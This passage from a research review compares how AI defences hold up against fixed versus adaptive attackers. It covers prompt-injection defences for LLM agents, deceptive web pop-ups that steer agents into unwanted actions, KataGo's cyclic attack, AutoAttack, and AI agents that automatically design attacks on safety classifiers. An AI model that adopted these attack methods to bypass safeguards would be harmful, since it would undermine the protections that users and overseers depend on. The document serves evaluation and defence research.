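| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
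| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |

For both models, the PIGuard filter was the best of these defences on the fixed test and the worst on the adaptive test. On Qwen, the most successful fixed attack against it worked in 5.7% of cases, and the most successful search in the adaptive test worked in 50%. Across all seven defences, the highest attack success rate on Qwen averaged 21.7% on the fixed test and 41.8% on the adaptive test.

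Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable in all 40. With only 40 cases, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases avoids the selection problem. On that comparison, PIGuard blocked about nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would have worked on Qwen but gave no measurable protection against the searches.

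MetaSecAlign's good result carried over better. It ranked second on the fixed test and first on the adaptive one for both models, although Nasr and colleagues had reached a much higher attack success rate against it. Across the seven defences, the rank correlation between fixed and adaptive scores is about 0.1 for Qwen and −0.1 for Llama. Seven defences are too few to rule out a relationship, but a developer who chose among them by fixed score would have gained little.

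He and colleagues also trained Qwen on a set of fixed attacks plus newer ones that an automated attacker had found against it. The attacker had settled on two patterns that worked. Training reduced the average success rate of five unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, although the rate for one of them rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A new search for attacks still succeeded in 40% of cases, compared with 57.5% before training. The model had gained some general resistance, but much less than a test on the training attacks would suggest.

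Their defence, RETA, trains on a more varied set of attacks. It rewards the training attacker for finding attacks that differ from earlier ones, and teaches the model to check its actions against the user's request. Each of the six searches succeeded against RETA in at most 7.5% of cases. This is encouraging evidence that varied training carries over to attackers the model wasn't trained against. However, the searches were existing methods that He and colleagues reran on RETA, and nearly all of the thirteen image defences had also withstood reused attacks.

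The ranking of two defences can reverse when the attacker adapts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore injected text. One trains the model to give the same output with and without the injection, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, stored attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activity training. When Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%, respectively. The two tests used different benchmarks, which could account for some of the reversal. But activity training also did better against trained attackers on three of the other four models, though neither method helped much on one of them.

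### Why reused image tests kept their rankings

Evidence from ordinary image classification suggests the opposite. Researchers developed classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade, often adjusting their models to improve the test score. If that had caused serious overfitting, the best models on the old pictures should have lost much of their lead on new ones, but they did not.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They collected new pictures from the original sources, then selected and labelled them by the original instructions. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new pictures.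 AlexNet, a much older model, came 64th on both sets.

They divide the drop in accuracy into three parts:

drop = effect of tuning to the old test + effect of harder new pictures + chance

Chance could explain only about 1 point on ImageNet, because the new set had 10,000 pictures. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop varied between models. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so tuning should have made them drop further. Instead, the better models dropped less. On ImageNet, the results fit

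new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. A lead of 10 points became a lead of 11. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. They could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of the new candidate pictures, which suggests that most of the drop came from harder pictures. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the same pattern for handwritten digits, where researchers used "lost" digits that almost nobody had tested on before.

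The selection formula helps explain why choosing the top-scoring models did so little harm here. The ImageNet models ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy, while chance moved each score by about half a point. With true differences of 10 points and noise of half a point, the best of 100 models would score less than 0.1 points above its true accuracy.

This is good evidence for reusing a test when future cases come from the same source as past ones. The same could hold for a fixed suite if an agent's future opponents mostly copy known tricks, but an adversary who studies the agent is a different case.

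The new ImageNet pictures were the same for every classifier and somewhat harder for all of them, so the classifiers' ranking could stay the same. An adversary, however, can look at a defence and then choose whichever attack works against it, so one defence may do much worse while another hardly changes. On Qwen, the searches had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than the fixed attacks against PIGuard, but about the same against Sandwiching.

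Adversarial test sets can also be less varied than they look. The 420 cases in the fixed AgentDojo test used five families of attack, so a filter that recognises those families can score well on the whole test. Similarly, a classifier can pass a PGD test because its gradient is useless to the attack. Nobody has found such an easy way to score well on thousands of ordinary photographs without learning to recognise what is in them.

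An overfitted classifier may still be useful, since one whose accuracy drops from 83% to 72% on new pictures is still right about most of them. Nasr and colleagues argue that defenders can't rely on this kind of partial benefit in security. An attacker who finds a method that works can keep using it, so the attacks that the defence would have stopped no longer matter.

Developers could adapt the ImageNet approach to find out which kind of overfitting their agent has. They would first build a second suite of new adversaries, using the same designers and training methods as the first. A lower score on this suite would suggest that they had tuned the agent to particular adversaries. They would then run a new search for adversaries that beat the agent. If the agent did well on both suites but badly against the search, they would know that it had learned to handle little beyond a familiar kind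 of adversary.

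## Evidence from Go: defended programs against old and new adversaries

Go offers the clearest evidence on whether a defence against old adversaries also works against newly trained ones, because researchers have played the same defended programs against both. This research began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took humanoid figures that had learned simple contests through self-play, stopped training them, and trained adversaries against them for 3% as many steps as the self-play had taken. In a game where the adversary had to stop its opponent from getting past, it learned to fall over and curl into a ball. That would be a weak strategy against most opponents, but it threw this one off balance.

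Gleave and colleagues then trained the losing robot further against the adversary. Czempin and Gleave (2022) report in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the robot learned to resist that adversary but remained vulnerable to a new one trained from scratch, and that it got worse against its normal opponent. These robots were below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Researchers could test that explanation on Go programs, which play far better than people.

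### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program created by David Wu, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before it moves, KataGo searches promising lines of play, and each "visit" extends the search by one position. Without search, the strongest version in 2022 played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

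Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of this version. They could run its network on any position but did not use its weights. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against the frozen program. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat the program and not to imitate it.
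2. When the adversary searches, it picks its own moves with its own network and predicts the program's replies with the program's network.
3. Once the adversary wins often enough, it faces a harder opponent, which may be a later version of KataGo or the same version with more visits.

In step 2, the adversary normally assumes that KataGo plays directly from its network without searching. Simulating KataGo's search would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The shortcut can make an adversary look weaker than it is. One adversary won 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the shortcut, and 88% when it simulated the search.

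A game of Go ends when both players pass, and that adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule about passing and ran the training again. The second run found a different weakness, which the cyclic attack exploits.

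In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, as amateur players do almost every time. But according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays high many moves after it has irreversibly lost. The cyclic adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million. Timbers and colleagues had earlier beaten a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits.

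Amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues had suggested that such cycles become smaller as play improves. The adversary doesn't refute this, since it is a weak player, but a suite of strong Go players would never have included it. The attack was also easy to reuse once found. The adversary won games against other Go programs it had never trained on, and human experts learned to beat several top programs using the same strategy without computer help.

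### Training on positions from the attack

Wu started defending KataGo in December 2022. About 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo playing without search beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version until it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

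In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. After a year of training on attack positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Training that adversary further raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The paper's introduction doesn't state how many visits KataGo had in these results. The table shows more detailed results.

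| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained on this version | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained on this version | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained on this version | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
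| December 2023 | Gift, trained on this version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, from December 2023 | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
| May 2024 | Gift, from December 2023 | 512 | 0% | 4% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained on this version | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained on this version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, that this rule affects the best move in far fewer than one position in a thousand. When the developer changed the rule in positions from the attack, the network's predictions stayed the same.

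In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, one adversary's win rate against KataGo had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. A newly trained adversary still beat KataGo in most games, even at 65,536 visits, so a tester with only the two stored adversaries would have wrongly concluded that KataGo was nearly safe.

The last column counts all of an adversary's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from. An attacker who already has an old adversary may need much less additional training. Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2024 adversary from the one that Wang and colleagues had made a year before, which took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by a V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train KataGo.

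Training these adversaries took human adjustment as well as rerunning a fixed recipe. While training the gift adversary, for example, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging games to the move limit. They began to count such games as losses and then increased the penalty, which cut the share that reached the limit from 59% to 0%. A tester who had left the program running without these changes might have found a weaker attack and given KataGo a better score.

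### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If KataGo can learn to resist any particular adversary, a developer might keep finding new ones and training KataGo against them until none are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this, starting from the undefended 2022 version and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it. They kept games from earlier rounds in KataGo's training data so that it continued to learn from old attacks, much as AlphaStar's main agents kept playing against old players in their league.

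After nine rounds, the program beat all eight adversaries that the earlier rounds had produced, usually losing only a few percent of games. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against three adversaries it had not trained on. One was the ninth in the series, trained against the final program. The other two came from separate training runs that used the final program but none of its intermediate versions, as an outside attacker might. The table shows how often each adversary won.

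| New adversary | Compute as a share of the program's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Outsider that leaves many stones open to capture | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Outsider that begins by passing | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The first outside adversary used 1,401 GPU-days of compute, about 21% of the roughly 6,600 used for the defence, including all the adversaries the defence required. Its share of the program's total compute is smaller, slightly less than 5%, because that total of 28,296 GPU-days also includes KataGo's original training.

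All three new adversaries, like the earlier ones, used versions of the cyclic attack. The versions differed in such things as the size of the group inside the ring and where on the board the ring formed. A human player who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. The program had learned to handle the versions it had encountered, but not the attack in general.

The defended program had also become a weaker Go player. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 program beat it in 66% of games, so a developer choosing between the two by ordinary matches would have rejected the defended version.

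### How much the defence achieved

Nine rounds of defence made the program harder to attack when it searched deeply, but not at every level of search. At 4,096 visits, the two outside adversaries won 4% and 5% of games, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. The first outside adversary also stopped improving at that point. But at 256 visits, it won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

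Deep search didn't remove the weakness either, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had trained more than the outsiders and had faced every version of the program, which may have helped it find a better attack. Tseng and colleagues warn against reading much into the first outsider's lack of progress, because the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

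Luck and starting points seem to matter a lot in this kind of training. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo's own network made no visible progress in 50 million steps, whereas the best exploiters of DORA, the Diplomacy agent, had started from DORA's networks. Several adversaries in the middle rounds did badly against the versions of the program they trained against. Tseng and colleagues doubt that those versions were more robust, because the ninth adversary beat all of them.

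That result also supports storing adversaries. Each new adversary in the series could generally beat the earlier versions of the program, even though it had trained against a later one. The same thing happened with KataGo's official versions. At 65,536 visits, the adversary trained on the May 2024 version won 35% of its games against the December 2023 version, while the one trained on the December version itself won 27%. A tester who had both should have used the stronger one instead of assuming that the specially trained one would be best. Old adversaries were much less useful against later programs that had trained on their games.

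### Changing the network

Nearly all strong Go programs had used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that this might explain the cyclic weakness, because a network could learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns that don't work for a large ring. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can directly relate any two parts of the board.

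For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer version of KataGo from scratch. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of its three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which loses to amateurs and had not been trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the program now had 65,536 visits.

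This shows that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness, but finding the weakness took a lot of compute. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the adversary's extra training took about 409. Including its earlier training, the adversary used nearly five times as much compute as the transformer.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and got a more hopeful result. They trained a convolutional network and a mixed one on a million human games, then tested both against the original cyclic adversary. They took openings from 24 of the adversary's games against KataGo, each already containing a ring, and played each opening 30 times. The adversary won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which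 player would end up owning the stones, with a mean squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network.

So the mixed network probably handles rings better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. Testing with only the old adversary can be misleading. The original adversary won just 2.5% of games against the transformer built by Tseng and colleagues, while a new one trained against that transformer won 78%.

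### Training against a population

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never learn about positions that neither would normally create. Wu agrees that rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them well. Czempin and Gleave had already tested training an agent against many opponents at once as a possible remedy in two much simpler games.

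Czempin and Gleave used opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen agent and training the agent against all the frozen opponents. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps started losing, on average, to adversaries with fewer than 15 million steps of training. Adversaries needed almost twice as much training to start winning on average against agents that had trained with 80 opponents. Training with 80 opponents therefore made agents more robust to unfamiliar adversaries, but it took about 80 times as much compute as self-play. Oddly, the adversaries' average results against the self-play agents got worse with longer training, perhaps because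 the training was unstable.

The defence needed far fewer opponents in Simple Push, where one player has to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Agents trained with two opponents were about as robust as those trained with 16. New adversaries had to train for at least as long as the agent before they did better against it than its training opponents had. Even when they trained for twice as long as the agent, they did only slightly better.

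Czempin and Gleave's adversaries failed in the original Simple Push, so they modified the game to let the players send each other any of 50 signals that had no effect on the game or the score. A perfect player would ignore these signals, but self-play agents became vulnerable once they could receive them. This supports the idea that agents with more to observe are easier to confuse, though the two games are too simple to show how many opponents a Go program would need. Czempin and Gleave expect the number to depend on how many broad strategies a game has.

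### Would a large enough collection work?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little compute. Training their program over nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, or about 31 per round, which is roughly 0.14% of the compute that went into the undefended 2022 program. With about that much compute, a developer can raise a program's score against a known adversary from terrible to excellent.

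They think training a program against a large enough collection of attacks may therefore protect it fully. But producing the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence in their experiment, so they suggest developing faster ways to find a wide variety of adversaries. A program could then train against many more than nine.

Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* gives a reason to doubt that a collection alone would be enough. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and racing to capture another group or not. The group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided, and the positions differ in several other ways. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the many resulting flaws, more or less by chance, and then stop searching.

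Training an adversary for every kind of ring could quickly become impractical. Ten distinctions with two options each would give 1,024 kinds. The adversaries in the nine rounds took an average of 568 GPU-days each to train, so covering every kind would take about 580,000 GPU-days, or 27 times the compute used for the 2022 program. Training against some attacks would surely help the program resist others, which would reduce the number of adversaries needed. Nine adversaries didn't provide enough of this protection, but they may have been too similar because each one started from the previous one. Adversaries trained from separate starting points would be a fairer test of whether resistance carries over to other attacks.

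The gift attack may be easier to eliminate. Wu points out that KataGo only needs to look two or three moves ahead to avoid it, so extra search helps more than it does with rings. The adversary's win rate fell to zero after Wu added examples of the attack to KataGo's training. Some weaknesses may be narrow enough for a few examples to fix, but nobody has shown that a new search for attacks would fail to find another version.

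Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that don't rely on a list of known attacks. PSRO might discover strategies like the cyclic attack during training. They also point to DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, which was trained with a method that aims for an equilibrium. A program could also keep learning while attackers practise against it, so that an attacker would have to find and exploit a weakness before the program changed.

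KataGo gained new transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play significantly better at almost the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The new networks may handle circular groups better than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, which had trained for only a small fraction as long as KataGo, but there seem to be no published results yet from an adversary trained against them. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still included circular groups among the positions that Go programs struggle with.

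## What a failed attack shows, and whether results can be compared

The main objection to training a new adversary for each agent is that an attack may fail only because the adversary was weak, and this also makes agents hard to rank. The original cyclic adversary in Go, for example, stalled for a few hundred GPU-days before it learned to win. A tester who stopped training during the stall would have passed a program that loses almost every game to the fully trained adversary.

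Timbers and colleagues had a similar failure in chess when they trained exploiters against saved versions of their own copy of AlphaZero. The exploiters could beat a version trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. The agent still had plenty of room for improvement, since even with search it couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter, which started from a random network, never won a game and so had no wins to learn from. Repeat runs gave similar results. In this case, testing the agent against a stored opponent, Stockfish, revealed more about its limits than training an exploiter for a day on 68 specialised chips.

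### Two exploiters with different blind spots

In poker, Timbers and colleagues could measure how much their exploiters missed because they attacked three very simple strategies whose exact best responses they could compute. They attacked each strategy with their own learned search and with Lisý and Bowling's local best response. The table shows the exploiters' winnings in big blinds, added across two hands, one in each seat.

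| Evaluated agent | Exact best response | Learned search | Local best response | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

(The paper describes the game as limit hold'em in one place and as a no-limit version in another. The figures fit limit hold'em, because in no-limit poker with 200 big blinds on each side, the best response wins 50 per hand from a player who always calls.)

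Learned search missed 31% of what it could have won from the player who always calls. Local best response missed almost nothing against that player, because it assumes its opponent never bets, and this one never does. It missed 35% against the random player, because exploiting that player requires planning several moves ahead, which local best response can't do.

Either method ranks these three agents correctly because they are far apart, but it could misorder agents that are closer together. Suppose another agent could lose at most 7 big blinds on this scale, and local best response won all 7. By that method alone, the agent would look worse than the random player, which lost only 5.69. Taking the higher of the two results for each agent corrects the order, because learned search won 8.71 from the random player.

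In the table, the higher result is always within about 1% of the exact figure. Taking the higher result works this well because the two methods fail for different reasons. Two exploiters that share an assumption would probably miss the same flaws.

### Running one recipe on every model

AutoAttack applies the same idea to image classifiers. It counts a picture as a failure for the classifier if any of its four attacks succeeds:

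1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far.
2. The same search with a different loss.
3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the classifier's output scores.

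The different loss deals with overconfident classifiers. A classifier gives each label a score, and the usual loss converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying every score by a large number can cause this without changing any of the classifier's answers. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* therefore introduced a loss that ignores such scaling:

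loss = −(correct label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 10, 8 and 4 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −1/3. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong labels in turn.

The table shows the accuracy that four defended classifiers kept on CIFAR-10. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

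| Defence | Ordinary loss | New loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

A tester who used only the ordinary loss would have ranked Defence A first, though it has no robustness. Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 defended classifiers tested had lower accuracy than their developers had reported, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

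Defences for language models can also stop some attacks completely and fail against others. *SoK* (2026) describes tests in which one defence blocked every attempt by three known jailbreak methods, but a fourth method succeeded 66% of the time.

Retraining an attacker with the same method can also show which protection lasts. In *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) disguised the network traffic of household devices to keep eavesdroppers from identifying the devices. Attackers trained on undisguised traffic did 13% to 23% worse on three datasets. After retraining on disguised traffic, they recovered much of the loss on two datasets but not on the third. Testing only the original attackers would have suggested that the disguise worked on all three.

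### When the standard recipe isn't enough

*RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, keeps its results comparable by excluding classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each picture. No standard attack works reliably on all of these, so their results couldn't be compared with those of the accepted models.

AutoAttack gives a warning for an accepted model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. Square Attack has less information than the gradient attacks, so its success suggests that the gradients are misleading. A model that gets this warning should be tested with a further attack tailored to it. When the leaderboard had more than 120 entries, AutoAttack had flagged only one of them, Defence C in the table, whose accuracy fell to 7.4% after extra restarts.

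The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy any attack has produced for each model. For the top three CIFAR-10 models at the time, an additional attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The additional attack was also a gradient method, so this suggests only that AutoAttack had found most of the errors that gradient attacks could find on those models.

The warning can miss a defence that stops all four attacks, because it depends on one of them doing unexpectedly well. Researchers have tried to automate more of the tailoring. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that learns good starting points for each model and abandons pictures that seem too hard to attack.

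### Giving each agent the same attack

To compare two agents fairly, a tester should attack them with equal effort:

1. Set the same budget for each agent, including the computation, queries and human time spent on tuning the attack.
2. Run the recipe several times with different seeds and starting points. An exploiter might start from a random network, a copy of the agent or an adversary that beat a similar agent. The chess runs suggest that new seeds alone may not help.
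3. Attack an agent with a known flaw, using the same budget. This is a positive control. A tester could plant the flaw, for example by making a poker bot fold to one unusual bet size. If the attack misses it, a failure against other agents means little.
4. Record how often the attack succeeds at several budgets.
5. Try each successful adversary on the other agents too, and keep each agent's worst result.

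Attacking two agents with equal effort doesn't guarantee equally accurate estimates of how exploitable they are. Local best response used the same procedure on both poker players, yet it found 99% of what a best response could win from one and 65% from the other. A tester should therefore run at least two attack methods that work in different ways.

Developers don't always test rival defences the same way as their own. *RATION* (2026) proposes a system that limits what an AI agent can do when an action looks risky. Its developers allowed attackers up to 200 runs per task to adapt to RATION, but tested rival defences only with a benchmark's stored attacks. They acknowledge that this may make the rivals look safer than they are. A win for RATION would therefore be convincing, because it faced the harder test, but a loss wouldn't show that a rival was better.

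### How a larger budget can change the ranking

Suppose an attacker tries to make two agents misbehave on many tasks. On every task, each attempt against Agent A has a 5% chance of success. Agent B is completely safe on 80% of tasks, but on the other 20% each attempt has a 50% chance. If attempts are independent, the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeds within n attempts is

Agent A: 1 − 0.95^n

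Agent B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^n)

| Attempts allowed per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20.0% |

Agent A looks twice as safe as Agent B when attackers get one attempt, but Agent B is safer when they get five or more. Each ranking is correct for attackers with that number of attempts, so we can't tell which agent is better from a single figure that doesn't specify the number of attempts.

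*TRACE* (2026) proposes a measure that includes the attacker's effort:

cost per success = average budget spent per task / success rate

It then divides this by the same figure for an undefended model. The measure is useful, but it depends on when the attacker gives up. If the attacker stops after each success, Agent A takes 20 attempts per success whatever the limit on attempts per task. Agent B takes 10 if the limit is one attempt and about 42 if it is ten, because the attacker wastes more attempts on tasks where it can't succeed.

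A similar swap happened with real defences. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed deceptive pop-ups on copies of web pages and measured how often AI agents did what the attacker wanted, such as downloading a file. They first used fixed pop-ups. They then had a language model revise the pop-ups for each defence, with up to ten tries per page, and tested the selected version in three new runs. Browser agents could read a list of the page's buttons and links, while computer-use agents saw only a screenshot.

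| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adapted | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

The fixed pop-ups worked on the undefended agents, which served as a positive control. On the browser agent, SnapGuard beat DeAction by more than 50 points on the fixed pages but trailed it by 6.5 points on the adapted ones. SnapGuard clearly lost its lead, but the 6.5-point gap is uncertain because its standard error is roughly 2.5 to 4.4 points, depending on how similar the three runs on each page were. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages came from a check on how complex the screenshot looked, which the adapted pages could avoid.

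A comparison should also include ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would resist every attack. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent.

### What a flat curve means

If extra attempts stop producing new successes, the remaining tasks may be safe, as with Agent B, or the attacker may have exhausted the attacks it can find. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes tests in which one language model looks for security flaws in code that another has written. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the success rate rose from 20% of tasks with one attempt to 40% with 10 to 20 attempts. Weaker attackers levelled off earlier on the same code. A tester who used only a weak attacker would have seen a plateau that looked like evidence of safety.

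The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found a similar flattening in jailbreak tests on leading language models. Stored templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successes came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. A few rewrites were therefore enough for this kind of attacker, but another kind might have kept finding weaknesses.

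### Can software tailor an attack?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If software could study each defence and design an attack for it, a tester could use the same skilled attacker against every defence, which would remove much of the inequality that comes from relying on human experts.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents built on language models. The agents receive a defence's code and must write a program that alters 1,000 pictures within the usual limits. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, plus 24 that researchers had rewritten as clear exercises for a course.

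| Attacker | Published defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues reported costs of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Working through all 75 defences took 1 to 2.5 days on a machine with a single graphics processor. At those prices, a tester could easily afford to run several attackers on every new defence.

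Many of the attacks failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get 20 of the 51 published defences running in a form it could attack. None of the models in the earlier version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a software library, mostly because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. A developer could therefore pass this test with old, awkward code. The exercises are a useful positive control because they show that the agents can often break a defence once they can run and understand it.

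During training, the models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences. This probably explains little of the result, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate.

Newer agents have also designed stronger attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with more than 30 published attacks, then repeatedly proposed and tested new ones under a fixed computing budget. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 new harmful requests, the best published attack succeeded 48% of the time. With the same computing budget per attack, attacks from two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

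A separate run developed attacks on three unrelated models. The best attack from that run succeeded on all 50 prompt-injection test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best published attack succeeded on 82% of the cases, even after automatic tuning. The agents had never worked on MetaSecAlign, so they had found a better general attack, which testers could add to a standard set. All of these attacks need access to the target's weights.

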